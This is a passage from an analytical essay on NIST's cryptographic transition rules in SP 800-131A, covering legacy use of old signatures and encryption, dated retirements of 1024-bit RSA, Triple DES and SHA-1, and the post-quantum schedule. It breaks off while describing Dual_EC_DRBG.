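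Defenders of the status answer that an immediate ban would break systems that work. NIST faced this choice with 1024-bit RSA. In 2005 it planned to end signing with these keys by the end of 2010, partly because it expected attackers to be able to factor them by then. Factoring advanced more slowly than expected. The first factorisation of a 768-bit RSA number, reported in December 2009, took six months on sophisticated equipment, and the researchers estimated that a 1024-bit number would be a thousand times harder. Some widely used protocols still required 1024-bit keys, so NIST extended the date by three years and marked the keys as deprecated. This case supports the status better than the repeated delays over key transport do, because NIST had evidence that the extra risk was modest and a practical reason to accept it.

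Old equipment is the main obstacle to a quick ban. GovCIO Media's *Agencies Go Beyond Planning as Post-Quantum Deadlines Near* reports that legacy systems may need significant work before they can run new algorithms. It quotes Prathibha Rama, an engineer at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, who advises agencies to start with older hardware and embedded systems. According to MeriTalk, the government estimates that moving priority systems to quantum-resistant cryptography will cost about $7.1 billion, a significant part of it for replacing legacy systems that can't be upgraded. Even changing settings can be disruptive. To keep full use of keys that had become too short, a customer with the Thales device had to back them up, leave FIPS mode, which erased every key on the device, and then restore them.

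These costs justify giving people time, but they don't justify leaving out a final date. NIST gave existing systems more than four years to stop using three-key Triple DES, kept the cipher out of new ones and published the final date at the start. The 2024 draft sets no final date for signing with 2048-bit RSA keys. The pressure to replace quantum-vulnerable cryptography now comes largely from elsewhere. In *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a June memorandum, OMB director Vought (2026) ordered agencies to speed up their migration and submit their plans by 22 October.

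## Legacy use: verifying old signatures and decrypting old data

A ban on signing with 1024-bit RSA keys does not remove existing signatures. In Revision 1 (2015), Barker and Roginsky explained that legacy use was needed because agencies had protected a large quantity of data at 80 bits of strength before 2014, and people would still need to decrypt that data or check its signatures.

A court may have to decide in 2026 whether a tenant signed a lease in 2009. A veterans' hospital may need a patient's file that it encrypted with Triple DES in 2012. A government laboratory may want to reinstall the software for an instrument whose maker has closed and can no longer re-sign the installer.

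Replacing the old protection only partly solves the problem. A new signature shows that somebody vouches for the document today, but the original signer may have died, or may regret the contract and refuse to sign again. An archive can re-encrypt its files, but it normally has to decrypt them first, so a ban on decryption would also make it harder to move to a stronger algorithm.

### Handling legacy data under the 2024 draft

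Revision 2 defines legacy use in one sentence and adds that the user must accept a risk that grows with time. Barker and Roginsky's draft of Revision 3 has several paragraphs on how to handle the data after decryption or signature verification. It says that applications should, by default, treat the data as having no more assurance of integrity or confidentiality than unprotected data, and that user interfaces should clearly distinguish it from data processed with cryptography that is still acceptable.

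Revision 2 does not stop a document viewer from showing the same green tick beside a valid 1024-bit RSA signature and a valid 3072-bit one. Under the draft, the two should look different, and in most cases the viewer should not trust the 1024-bit signature without displaying a warning. An application can also avoid the risk altogether by treating the 1024-bit signature as invalid, even if it verifies.

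These are recommendations, because the draft uses "should" for them and reserves "shall" for requirements. If NIST adopted the text unchanged, an agency that kept the green tick would still comply. The only "shall" in this passage requires an application to treat the algorithm as disallowed if the risk is unacceptable for that application.

The default suits the weakest algorithms better than the rest. Three-key Triple DES has 112 bits of strength, so trying every key is far beyond any existing computer, and the main worry is its short block. The hospital's two-page file from 2012 is probably still secret, yet under the default the software should treat it as unencrypted. On the draft's schedule, checking an HMAC tag made with a 112-bit key and SHA-256 becomes legacy use on 1 January 2031. The tag would lose its assurance that day even if attacks on it had not improved. Users who see the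 same warning on sound and broken protection may learn to ignore it.

### Why weak encryption and weak signatures differ

An adversary who recorded an encrypted file in 2009 and can break its cipher in 2026 can read their own copy, so forbidding the owner to decrypt the file does not protect its contents. Barker and Roginsky recommend telling the user that confidentiality has been lost and revoking or replacing any secrets that may be exposed. This works for passwords and keys, but not for information that can't be replaced, such as a medical history.

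A forged signature, by contrast, causes harm only when somebody relies on it to pay an invoice, grant access or install a program. The person or program that checks the signature also controls that decision, so not relying on the signature prevents the harm.

Re-encrypting the file in 2026 does not protect the copy that the adversary recorded in 2009. A signature, however, can still be trusted after its algorithm fails if somebody reliably recorded beforehand that the signature existed.

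Decrypting old data can also mislead, although the draft's paragraph on weak encryption covers only the loss of secrecy. Someone who has recovered an old symmetric key can use it to encrypt a false file and swap that file into an archive. Unless the archive has a sound authentication tag, decryption may not reveal the swap, and anyone who acts on the file's contents runs the same risk as with a forged signature. The draft's general default covers this case because it gives no assurance of integrity either.

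Software must also check every layer of protection. A message may be encrypted with AES-256, which is acceptable, while the AES key was encrypted with a 1024-bit RSA key. Anyone who breaks the RSA key gets the AES key, so a program that checks only AES-256 would fail to give the user a necessary warning.

### A document from 2009, checked in 2026

An agency finds a contract dated 12 March 2009 in 2026. It carries a former supplier's signature, made with a 1024-bit RSA key and SHA-1. Both were permitted in 2009, and checking them is now legacy use. The software proceeds as follows:

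1. It hashes the contract with SHA-1 and gets a 160-bit value h.
2. It takes the supplier's public key (n, e) and the signature s, and computes s^e mod n.
3. It checks the padding in the result and compares the hash inside with h. They match, so the software reports a valid signature.

The match shows that somebody with the private exponent d signed a document with this hash. In 2009 that was almost certainly the supplier, unless someone had stolen the key. In 2026 it could also be anyone who has since factored n. Factoring n takes roughly 2^80 operations, which few attackers could afford, but the price keeps falling.

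SHA-1 hashes the date "12 March 2009" along with the rest of the text, so nobody can change it without invalidating the signature. But whoever signs a document can write any date in it. A forger who recovers d in 2026 can draft a new contract, date it 12 March 2009 and sign it, and the signature will verify. No further calculation on the contract and its signature can distinguish the forgery from a genuine one. Barker and Roginsky use this case to illustrate why the risk of legacy use grows, because the signature supposedly dates from when the algorithm was acceptable, but the verifier cannot establish when it was really made.

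This is a problem for the definition of legacy use, which covers only information that is already protected. Whether the contract qualifies depends on when the supplier signed it. A rule accepting 1024-bit signatures from before 2014 would not prevent forgery on its own, because a forger could backdate the signature.

Even a strong algorithm doesn't prevent backdating. The owner of a 3072-bit key can sign a contract today and date it 2009, but nobody else can do so in the owner's name while the key is secure. Once outsiders can break the key, they can do the same, and the owner can disown a genuine contract by claiming that someone forged it.

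### Evidence of the date

Now suppose the agency's records office logged the contract when it arrived on 16 March 2009, and recorded the SHA-256 hash of the whole file, including the signature. In 2026 an archivist hashes the file again and gets the same value. Finding a different file with that hash is infeasible, so if the log is accurate, this file existed by 16 March 2009.

A forger would therefore have had to break the supplier's key by that date, nine months before researchers reported factoring even a 768-bit RSA number. The signature is again about as convincing as it was in 2009. Someone could have stolen the key by then, but a check made in 2009 couldn't have ruled that out either.

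The log shows that the file has not changed since March 2009, but not who agreed to the contract. That evidence comes from the signature, which connects the contract to the supplier's key but does not establish a date.

In the draft, Barker and Roginsky mention local log files as a possible reason to trust a legacy signature, but add that the remaining risk depends heavily on how well cryptographic and other measures protect the log. If any clerk can edit old entries, a forger with a clerk's help can add a false one. If the office protected the log with 1024-bit signatures, an attacker who can break such keys may be able to forge the log as well. A copy kept on write-once discs or by another organisation does not depend on an algorithm in this way.

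Under the draft, the verifier should obtain assurance that nobody altered the signature before the algorithm moved to legacy use. Read literally, this covers the wrong period, because forgery becomes easier after the move. The verifier needs to know that the signature existed before the move and has not changed since, which is presumably what the passage means. Even then, the cut-off is too early for some genuine signatures. Verifying 1024-bit RSA signatures became legacy use in 2011, but agencies could create them for three more years, so a contract signed in 2012 would not qualify for the exception, however good the log.

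The agency's own log may satisfy the agency, but the supplier can object that the agency wrote it. A trusted timestamp comes from a third party, called a timestamping authority. The agency sends the authority a hash of the signed contract. The authority adds the current time, signs the hash and time together, and returns the result. It never sees the contract, and anyone can later check its signature.

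The authority's signature on the timestamp can also become insecure. If the authority used a 1024-bit RSA key in 2009, checking the timestamp in 2026 is also legacy use, and a forger might be able to fake both the timestamp and the contract's signature. To prevent this, archives renew timestamps while the authority's algorithm is still sound. The new timestamp uses a stronger algorithm and covers the contract, its signature and the old timestamp. For the 2009 contract, a renewal in 2013 with a 2048-bit key and SHA-256 would have been enough to last until today. A first timestamp obtained in 2026 would prove only that the contract existed in 2026.

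NIST SP 800-102, *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness*, discusses timestamps as a way to establish when someone signed. After a review that began in November 2024, NIST proposed to withdraw the publication and invited comments until 12 May 2025. Barker and Roginsky do not cite it in the 2024 draft, where they mention logs but not timestamps. An agency with many old signatures would benefit from a replacement for SP 800-102, because timestamps are better evidence than logs in a dispute with an outsider.

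### Collisions and documents that already exist

The 2009 contract's short RSA key is a bigger problem than its use of SHA-1. Researchers have produced a SHA-1 collision, but the contract already existed when they did.

In a collision attack, the attacker prepares a harmless document and a harmful one with the same hash, then gets someone to sign the harmless one. Once signers stop using SHA-1, attackers can no longer get the SHA-1 signatures this attack needs.

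To replace a contract that an honest supplier signed in 2009, an attacker must find a different document with the same hash, called a second preimage. By brute force, this takes about 2^160 attempts for a 160-bit hash, compared with about 2^80 for a collision. The attacks that made SHA-1 collisions practical do not make second preimages practical to find.

Some risk remains that whoever drafted the 2009 contract had already prepared a second version with the same hash. The log entry also reduces this risk, because the drafter would have had to find the collision by March 2009, eight years before the first public one. But the computation needed to find collisions had been falling since 2005, so a very well-funded drafter could conceivably have done it.

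Signatures with the same legacy-use status can differ greatly in strength. Suppose one signature from 2009 was made with a 1024-bit key and SHA-256, and another with a 2048-bit key and SHA-1. Checking either is legacy use. Anyone who factors the 1024-bit key can sign anything in the supplier's name. With the 2048-bit key, an outsider must either find a second preimage or have gotten the supplier to sign one of two colliding documents. The SHA-1 signature is therefore much better evidence today. In Revision 2, Barker and Roginsky limit a signature's strength to the collision resistance of its hash function. That is the right measure for someone about to sign, but it understates how hard it is to tamper with a document signed long ago.

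### Earlier advice on reducing the risk

Revision 1 had an appendix on how to reduce the risk of legacy use. The table compares its advice with the 2024 draft.

| Old protection | Revision 1, Appendix A (2015) | Revision 3 draft (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Treat the data as exposed if an adversary may have the ciphertext; data in secure storage may still be safe; encrypt again before sending | Tell the user that confidentiality is lost; revoke or replace exposed secrets |
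| MAC | Keep the message and its tag in secure storage | Only the general default for legacy data |
| Signature | Remember the risk of accepting a forgery | Treat as invalid or show a warning, unless other evidence supports it |

The older advice on encryption is more useful to an archivist. In it, Barker and Roginsky ask whether an adversary could have obtained the ciphertext. Data on a tape that has never left a vault may still be confidential even if the cipher is now weak. Before sending the data anywhere, the archive must strengthen the encryption, either by re-encrypting the data or by super-encrypting it, which adds a stronger layer around the existing ciphertext. Super-encryption doesn't require decrypting the file first, but its eventual reader still has to remove the old layer, so legacy decryption remains necessary.

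For MACs, the appendix warns that an attacker who recovers the shared key can compute valid tags for new messages. It therefore advises storing the message and tag securely, although the protection then comes mostly from the storage, and the tag mainly catches accidental damage. The draft has no separate advice on MACs. Like a forged signature, a forged tag does harm when someone acts on the message, so it would be sensible to extend the warning about signatures to MACs.

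The appendix is weakest on signatures. It explains that an attacker might derive the private key from the public one, alter the document and sign it again, but only tells users to keep that risk in mind. It doesn't suggest adding a warning to the software or looking for evidence of when the document was signed.

Revision 2, in force since March 2019, removed the whole appendix, and its change history doesn't explain why. The only remaining trace is a footnote about adversaries who capture ciphertext and decrypt it later, which still refers to Appendix A, now the list of references. Revision 2 leaves users and their organisations to find ways of reducing the risk, but it doesn't prevent agencies from following the 2015 advice.

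### Key lengths that NIST never approved

Legacy use allows keys only down to the shortest length that NIST ever approved, which is 1024 bits for RSA signatures. In Revision 2, Barker and Roginsky set the minimum at 160 bits for ECDSA, the standard elliptic-curve signature scheme. The minimum for DSA is 512 bits because a 2000 edition of FIPS 186 included that length.

The minimum key length for legacy use depends on which lengths were once approved, so it can be a poor guide to strength. A 768-bit RSA signature has no legacy status, while a 512-bit DSA signature does, even though it is far easier to forge. The 2024 draft also requires the length of an RSA modulus to be a multiple of 256 bits, in line with the lengths in earlier standards. Signatures from a 1024-bit key therefore qualify, but those from a 1100-bit key do not, although the longer key is harder to factor.

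As with short KMAC keys, this makes sense as a test of whether a legitimate signature could exist. The status does not indicate how easily someone could have forged a signature, so a verifier who wants to know that should look at the key length. For 512-bit DSA, treating the document as unsigned is the right default.

### Is legacy use disallowance by another name?

Critics could object that the draft permits a program to check an old signature but advises treating the signature as invalid anyway. If nobody may rely on the result, they could argue, NIST might as well have disallowed the check.

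The objection does not apply to encrypted data. Legacy use lets the hospital read its patient's file, and a ban on decryption would make the file useless. The objection also does not apply to Revision 2, which lets users rely on an old signature if they accept the risk. Revision 2 raises the opposite problem, that software can present a weak signature as simply valid.

Under the draft, checking an old signature still has some value. A failure means that the document, the signature or the public key is not the original. A pass proves little by itself, because a forger could have produced the signature, but it becomes valuable with evidence of the signing date. If NIST disallowed the check, the agency with the 2009 contract could not use the supplier's signature even with a perfect log, and the log alone does not show who signed.

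Legacy-use algorithms still count as approved under FIPS 140-3 when people follow the rules, as Archer explains, so a vendor can keep a function for checking old signatures among the approved services of a validated module.

The objection is strongest for machines that act without human involvement. A device that checks the signature on a firmware update before installing it has no user to read a warning, and seldom has a record from the time of signing. It can only install the update or refuse it, and if it follows the draft's advice it refuses, just as it would if NIST had disallowed the check. The laboratory with the orphaned instrument is better off, because its staff can look for the original disc, or ask another customer for a checksum recorded years ago, before deciding whether to install the software.

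## Dated transitions, from Triple DES to post-quantum cryptography

Signing with a 1024-bit RSA key became disallowed on 1 January 2014. Barker and Roginsky had given agencies three years' notice by including the date in the first edition of SP 800-131A. For many of the status changes in SP 800-131A, NIST publishes the date well before the change takes effect.

### How to read a dated entry

In Revision 2, the entry for encryption with three-key Triple DES reads "Deprecated through 2023, Disallowed after 2023". Agencies could therefore encrypt with the cipher at their own risk through 31 December 2023, and after that only if other NIST guidance specifically allowed it. The entry has no start date, but Barker and Roginsky write in the text below it that the deprecation began when NIST published the revision, on 21 March 2019.

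The date applies to encryption, regardless of when the agency bought the software or generated the key. In January 2024, an agency could no longer encrypt with a key from 2022, but it could still decrypt a file encrypted on the last day of 2023, because decryption was legacy use.

"Deprecated through" and "deprecated after" are easy to mix up. In the 2024 draft of Revision 3, creating HMAC tags with SHA-1 is "deprecated through 2030", and signing with a 2048-bit RSA key is "deprecated after 2030". On 1 January 2031, the SHA-1 use becomes disallowed and the RSA use becomes deprecated.

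Revision 2 lists certain older key-agreement methods only as "disallowed after 2020", without stating their status before then. An entry with no date, such as "acceptable" for AES, does not indicate how long that status will last.

### Why buyers and builders need the date early

An agency that renewed a seven-year lease on card readers in 2020 could see that their Triple DES encryption would become disallowed in the fourth year. It could ask for AES from the start, or for a free upgrade by the end of 2023. Without the date, it would probably have had to pay for the change itself. The date also helps the manufacturer plan the last production run of the old model and justify the cost of the new one.

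The notice has to be long because new cryptography reaches users slowly. In the November 2024 draft of their post-quantum road map, Moody and colleagues explain that a typical migration takes 10 to 20 years because companies have to build the new algorithm into products, and customers have to buy the products and have their engineers fit them into existing systems.

Some devices check the signatures on their firmware with code that nobody can update after manufacture. Suppose an agency buys a sensor in 2027 that accepts only RSA signatures and will stay in service until 2042. The post-quantum schedule disallows signing with RSA after 2035, so for its last seven years the sensor could receive no new firmware signed within the rules. Moody and colleagues therefore advise designing such devices to require quantum-resistant signatures from the start if they may still be in use when a sufficiently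 large quantum computer exists.

A rule called Mosca's theorem, after the mathematician Michele Mosca, applies to secret data. Let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the number of years the migration will take, and Z the number of years until someone builds a quantum computer that can break the old algorithm. If X + Y is greater than Z, some of the data will be exposed while it must still be secret.

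An agency might start migrating at the end of 2026, need eight years to finish and have to keep each file secret for ten. It would protect its last file with the old algorithm in 2034, and that file would have to stay secret until 2044. If the quantum computer arrives at the end of 2040, Z is 14 and X + Y is 18, so files from 2031 to 2034 would lose their secrecy early. To avoid this, the agency would have to finish migrating by the end of 2030.

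The rule's weakness is that nobody knows Z. A published transition date doesn't remove that uncertainty, but it gives organisations that can't estimate Z themselves a date to plan for. The date is not NIST's forecast of when the quantum computer will arrive.

### The 80-bit level, 2005 to 2015

NIST announced in 2005, in SP 800-57 Part 1, that the federal minimum security strength would rise from 80 to 112 bits by the end of 2010. The 2011 edition of SP 800-131A confirms this plan but describes a delay. From 2011, NIST strongly recommended 112 bits, but agencies that accepted the risk could use 80 bits until the end of 2013.

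The extension was based on the slow progress of factoring. Barker and Roginsky inferred from the record factorisation of December 2009 that 1024-bit numbers would probably not be factored for another six or seven years, so the new date was still about three years before the expected break.

The 80-bit algorithms did not all end on the same day, as these entries from the 2011 edition show.

| Algorithm and use | Acceptable through | Own-risk period | Disallowed from |
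|---|---|---|---|
| Signing with 1024-bit RSA or DSA keys, or elliptic-curve keys of 160 to 223 bits | 2010 | 2011–2013 (deprecated) | 2014 |
| Signing with SHA-1 | 2010 | 2011–2013 (deprecated) | 2014 |
| Creating HMAC tags with keys of 80 to 111 bits | 2010 | 2011–2013 (deprecated) | 2014 |
| Encrypting with two-key Triple DES | 2010 | 2011–2015 (restricted) | 2016 |
| Encrypting with Skipjack | 2010 | None | 2011 |

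The evidence for the extension concerned RSA, but NIST also applied the extension to elliptic-curve and HMAC keys. Slow progress in factoring is not evidence of how hard those keys are to break. A common date was still convenient because a single protocol often uses several of these algorithms.

Skipjack, a cipher the US government introduced in the 1990s, got no extension and was already disallowed for encryption when the 2011 edition appeared. Barker and Roginsky give no reason, but probably few systems still depended on it.

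The revised date held. Revision 2 lists signing with 1024-bit keys as disallowed, without another extension.

### Triple DES, 2017 to 2023

In 2011 three-key Triple DES was acceptable with no end date. Barker and Roginsky referred readers to SP 800-57 for any missing dates, which puts the move from 112-bit to 128-bit security at the end of 2030. A manufacturer could reasonably have expected to sell Triple DES equipment to the government until then.

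Cryptomathic describes attacks on Triple DES that exploit its short block. After these attacks, NIST announced a plan in 2017 to retire the cipher. Revision 2 of SP 800-131A put the plan into effect in March 2019 and set an end date of 31 December 2023.

Security strength was thus a poor guide to how long Triple DES would last. Its 112-bit strength would have kept it in use through 2030, but NIST retired it seven years earlier because of its block size. Owners of existing systems had about six years' notice from the first announcement, or just under five from when the retirement date was published.

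Barker and Roginsky keep this date in the 2024 draft, which describes Triple DES as disallowed for encryption since the start of 2024. They also drop the earlier reservation, which had left room for exceptions in other NIST guidance.

### SHA-1, 2011 to 2030

SHA-1 has needed three timetables because its uses depend on different properties.

SHA-1 signing followed the same schedule as the 80-bit keys and was deprecated from 2011 through 2013. This is harder to justify than the extension for RSA. Factoring had progressed more slowly than expected, but attacks on SHA-1 had progressed faster, and finding a collision already took much less than 2^80 work. Barker and Roginsky acknowledged the reported attacks in 2011 but said they would treat SHA-1's strength as 80 bits "for the purpose of discussion". Their appendix on the extension discusses only keys. The first public collision came in 2017,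 about three years after the ban on new SHA-1 signatures.

The 2013 date held for most signers. Revision 2 still lets NIST make exceptions for particular protocols, and the 2024 draft removes even those.

SHA-1 became legacy use for verifying signatures at the start of 2011, when signing with it was still only deprecated. Neither Revision 2 nor the draft sets an end date for verification.

SHA-1's remaining uses include HMAC, key derivation and random bit generation. It was acceptable for these in 2011 and still is in Revision 2, provided the application does not need collision resistance. In the draft, Barker and Roginsky deprecate these uses through 31 December 2030 and disallow them for applying protection after that date. Processing older data then becomes legacy use. Random bit generators based on SHA-1 have no legacy status, because reading old data does not require rerunning the generator.

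The known attacks on SHA-1 break its collision resistance, which HMAC does not depend on, so the draft's date for HMAC is not a response to an attack on HMAC. Removing SHA-1 from a product also prevents its accidental use for signatures.

The draft sets the same end date for SHA-224 and two other hash functions with 224-bit outputs, all of which have 112-bit collision resistance. NIST asked reviewers whether this date would be an unacceptable burden on implementers or users. Asking this in a draft is useful because the date is easier to correct then than after companies have built products around it.

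### A date that moved after it had passed

The worst delay was for key-establishment methods outside NIST's specifications. NIST had planned to disallow them after 2017 but then allowed them until the end of 2020 or 2023.

Revision 1 was still current at the end of 2017, so under its text the RSA methods became disallowed on 1 January 2018. In Revision 2, published in March 2019, Barker and Roginsky deprecated the methods with effect from publication, which allowed their use again. Agencies that had paid to remove them on time then learned that they could have waited.

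The change history in Revision 2 lists the new key-establishment dates without giving a reason. NIST announced the extension for 1024-bit keys close to the original deadline, with an explanation that readers could check. A vendor deciding whether to trust the next date would learn more from the key-establishment case, because it had no such explanation.

NIST seems to have kept to the later dates. The 2024 draft disallows starting a key exchange with one of these methods and classifies processing old exchanges as legacy use.

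### The post-quantum schedule

The largest transition is away from RSA, elliptic-curve cryptography and Diffie-Hellman, which lets two parties agree on a secret key over a public channel. A large quantum computer could break all three, so NIST calls them quantum-vulnerable.

In August 2024 NIST published its first three general-purpose replacements. FIPS 203 specifies ML-KEM, a key-encapsulation mechanism that lets two parties establish a shared secret key. FIPS 204 and FIPS 205 specify the signature algorithms ML-DSA and SLH-DSA.

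NIST had planned to end all 112-bit cryptography on 1 January 2031. An agency with 2048-bit RSA keys would have had to move to 3072-bit keys, then replace RSA altogether a few years later. In the October 2024 draft of Revision 3, Barker and Roginsky proposed deprecating 112-bit signatures and key establishment after 2030 instead of disallowing them, so that agencies could move straight to the quantum-resistant algorithms.

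Skipping the move to 3072-bit RSA makes sense against a quantum computer, which would break it soon after 2048-bit RSA, but agencies that wait keep a thinner safety margin against ordinary computers for longer. Barker and Roginsky saw no imminent danger at 112 bits, but they wrote that NIST would require 128 bits if attacks became viable, and that prudent users should consider moving on the original date anyway. NIST now plans to raise the minimum for TLS to 128 bits, so some web servers could have to migrate twice after all.

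The draft keeps the 2031 date for symmetric ciphers and hash functions, because they don't face a second migration. The best known quantum attack on AES is Grover's algorithm, which can search 2^128 keys in about 2^64 steps. Christof Zalka proved that the full speed-up is possible only if the steps run one after another. If M machines share the search, each needs about 2^64/√M steps, so a million machines finish only a thousand times sooner than one. Barker and Roginsky conclude that AES will remain safe for a very long time, barring new weaknesses.

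The October draft had no final date for RSA, but it marked the affected entries with an asterisk to show that the post-quantum transition would change them. Three weeks later, the draft road map, NIST IR 8547, gave the date as 2035. The final version followed on 27 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, it deprecates quantum-vulnerable public-key algorithms after 2030 and disallows them under NIST's standards and guidelines after 2035.

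IR 8547 describes NIST's plans, whereas SP 800-131A holds the statuses themselves. In the draft of IR 8547, Moody and colleagues said that NIST would revise SP 800-131A with more detailed schedules. Until it does, an agency that consults only Revision 2 will find signing with 2048-bit RSA listed as acceptable. In its introduction, Barker and Roginsky warn that 112 bits of security will not be enough for data that needs protection beyond 2030, but they leave the moves to 128 bits and to post-quantum algorithms to a future revision and give no end date for RSA.

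Executive Order 14412, which the President signed in June 2026, and OMB's Memorandum M-26-15 set earlier deadlines for the most important systems. These include high-value assets, whose loss would seriously harm an agency's work or the country, and high-impact systems, where a breach could have severe or catastrophic effects. MeriTalk reports that agencies must give the same priority to other systems with highly sensitive data, including information they expect to remain sensitive in 2030. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems.

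Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* reports a separate deadline for TLS 1.3, the current version of TLS, under Executive Order 14306 and the same memorandum. The table gives the combined schedule.

| Date | Change | Systems affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2030 | Agencies must support TLS 1.3 by this date | Federal agencies |
| 31 December 2030 | Last day for adopting quantum-resistant key establishment | Priority systems |
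| 1 January 2031 | RSA, elliptic-curve and Diffie-Hellman methods become deprecated | All systems under NIST's rules |
| 1 January 2031 | Symmetric ciphers and hash functions below 128 bits become disallowed for new protection (2024 draft) | All systems under NIST's rules |
| 31 December 2031 | Last day for adopting quantum-resistant signatures | Priority systems |
| 1 January 2036 | RSA, elliptic-curve and Diffie-Hellman methods become disallowed | All systems under NIST's rules |

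Key establishment comes first because an adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. A login is safe if nobody can break the algorithm when it takes place.

The order limits the choice that "deprecated" status gives owners of priority systems. Under NIST's status alone, a data owner could assess the risk and rely on RSA for key establishment until the end of 2035. Under the order, the owner of a high-value asset loses that choice after 2030. For signatures, the owner keeps it for one year, 2031, when RSA is deprecated but the order does not yet require a replacement.

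### What happened to the 2035 goal

Press accounts of the final road map differ on the 2035 schedule. ExecutiveGov writes that Executive Order 14412 shortened it, while MeriTalk writes that the broader goal of finishing by 2035 remains.

The goal comes from National Security Memorandum 10, a presidential directive, which Moody and colleagues quote in the 2024 draft: to mitigate "as much of the quantum risk as is feasible by 2035". The earlier deadlines in all three press accounts apply to high-value, high-impact or similarly sensitive systems, so ExecutiveGov's description fits those systems. The 2035 goal still applies to all others, and NIST disallows the old algorithms after that year.

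The memorandum is less strict than the NIST status, however. An agency that has migrated most of its systems by the end of 2035 may have done what was "feasible", but any system that still signs with RSA the next day is using an algorithm disallowed under NIST's schedule.

### Hybrids and the meaning of the 2035 date

A hybrid scheme combines a quantum-vulnerable algorithm with a quantum-resistant one, so that an attacker has to break both. This guards against unexpected attacks on the newer algorithm's mathematics, such as the theoretical but impractical lattice attack of November 2026.

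Moody (2024) announced the draft road map on NIST's public mailing list under the subject line *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, which misprints the report's number as 8647 instead of 8547. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein asked whether disallowing elliptic curves after 2035 would also rule out hybrid schemes that contain them. Andrew Regenscheid of NIST replied that it would not, provided the hybrid stays secure even if the approved algorithm is its only secure component.

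By his explanation, "disallowed" in effect means that users must assume anyone can forge a signature made with the algorithm or recover a key established with it. A disallowed algorithm may still be present, but it adds no security strength. John Mattsson of Ericsson gave the example of a hybrid of ML-KEM-512 and the elliptic curve P-521, which would count as 256 bits strong until 2035 because of the curve, and then drop to 128 bits.

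A 2035 deadline also affected the details of protocols being designed in 2024. A hybrid joins two shared secrets end to end and derives the working key from the result. NIST's guidance required the secret from an approved method to come first. One proposed combination for TLS put the elliptic-curve secret first, because certified implementations of that curve were more common. Darren Johnson of Thales pointed out that the curve would lose its approval in 2035, which would leave an unapproved secret first. Russ Housley, another participant, warned that every implementer would then have to change software that already worked together.

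The draft road map partly addressed this, since Moody and colleagues said NIST would let secrets from ML-KEM fill the approved position. That would not reverse the order in protocols that had put the elliptic-curve secret first. Engineers could raise the problem before the protocol was widely used only because NIST had published the date.

### Algorithms that skip a grade

Skipjack went directly from acceptable to disallowed at the end of 2010. The 2024 draft of Revision 3 would make the same change at the end of 2030 for generating HMAC and KMAC tags with keys of 112 to 127 bits.

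In the draft, an HMAC tag made with SHA-1 and a 256-bit key is already deprecated, while one made with SHA-256 and a 112-bit key is acceptable. Both become disallowed on the same day, but only the owner of the SHA-1 tag has to examine the risk beforehand.

A reasonable explanation is that SHA-1 has a known weakness, while a 112-bit key will fall short only when the minimum rises. The parties can also usually fix this easily by generating a longer key for the same algorithm, so "acceptable through 2030" is probably enough warning for them.

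Replacing RSA takes far longer than lengthening a MAC key, so the same jump drew an objection when NIST proposed it for RSA. In the 2024 draft of IR 8547, RSA and elliptic-curve keys of 112 bits of strength would be deprecated after 2030 and disallowed after 2035. Stronger keys, such as 3072-bit RSA, would go straight from acceptable to disallowed at the end of 2035. After Moody announced the draft, Mike Gardiner replied on the list that it seemed odd to treat an algorithm as acceptable a few months before forbidding it, and suggested marking all the algorithms as deprecated in 2030 or 2033.

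NIST could have answered that no further warning was needed because everyone would know the date. That answer works for a MAC key but poorly for encryption, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic well before the ban and decrypt it later. A data owner who used 3072-bit RSA in November 2035 to protect a medical record would have had no duty to examine this risk, although the record might need protection for another 30 years. Under a deprecated status, the owner would at least have had to consider it.

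The final road map removes the jump. MeriTalk and Help Net Security both report that NIST will deprecate quantum-vulnerable public-key cryptography after 2030, without limiting this to weaker keys, and Ivezic notes that it covers RSA at every approved size. This is the earlier of Gardiner's two suggestions, though NIST may have had other reasons for adopting it. Keys of every length will now be deprecated from 2031 to 2035.

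Paulo Barreto, a cryptographer, found a different mismatch in the draft. It would disallow 112-bit symmetric cryptography at the end of 2030, which he took to include SHA-224, but would only deprecate elliptic-curve signatures of the same strength, which he thought needed such a hash function. The two rules are compatible because FIPS 186 allows a signer with a 224-bit curve to hash with SHA-256 and use the first 224 bits of the result. But a device that supports only SHA-224 would have to stop signing five years before its key was disallowed.

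### Can a date move forward?

The delays above all gave users more time. Mike Ounsworth commented on the list that the draft road map gave NIST no way to move the dates earlier if quantum computing advanced faster than expected.

Moody and colleagues wrote in their draft that guidelines for particular applications could set earlier dates than the general schedule, and named TLS as a likely case. The 2026 executive order set earlier dates for priority systems. For other systems, the draft includes no trigger, such as a particular advance in quantum hardware, that would shorten the schedule. NIST could still shorten it in a new revision, but users would then lose some of the notice that made the original date valuable.

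Ounsworth also objected that a schedule defined by bits of strength could shift as attacks improve. If someone found a much better factoring method, 2048-bit RSA would no longer provide 112 bits, and its status would be unclear. In the draft of Revision 3, Barker and Roginsky avoid most of this problem by listing key lengths alongside strengths, so a 2048-bit key stays in its row until NIST moves it. The drawback is that the key would keep its status even after such a discovery, until NIST changed it.

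Mattsson welcomed a clear date but argued that early implementations of the new algorithms often have serious bugs, and that a 2035 deadline would force companies to put the first available ones into production. He therefore expected Ericsson and most of its industry to choose hybrids, which run the old and new algorithms together. Without hybrids, an early deadline can lead users to replace an algorithm that may fail later with software that may fail now. MeriTalk reports that the final road map accepts hybrids only as a temporary measure, because they add complexity and cost. Companies that choose hybrids will therefore still need a second change to remove the old algorithm.

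## Downgrades without notice and doubts that change no status

NIST could plan the end of 1024-bit RSA years ahead because factoring improved at a fairly steady pace. Other weaknesses become public suddenly, in a single paper or news report. NIST must then either change the algorithm's status at once, without notice to users, or leave it unchanged.

### Dual_EC_DRBG, 2006 to 2015

Cryptographic software usually gets its keys from a deterministic random bit generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence of bits that outsiders can't predict. NIST approved four of these generators in SP 800-90 in June 2006. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, used an elliptic curve and came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the US government's classified systems.

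The generator keeps a secret number, its state, and uses two fixed points on the curve, P and Q. Multiplying a point by a number gives another point, and recovering the number from the two points is infeasible. Each round has two steps:

1. Multiply P by the old state. The x-coordinate of the result becomes the new state, s.
2. Multiply Q by s. The x-coordinate of the result, without its first 16 bits, is the output.

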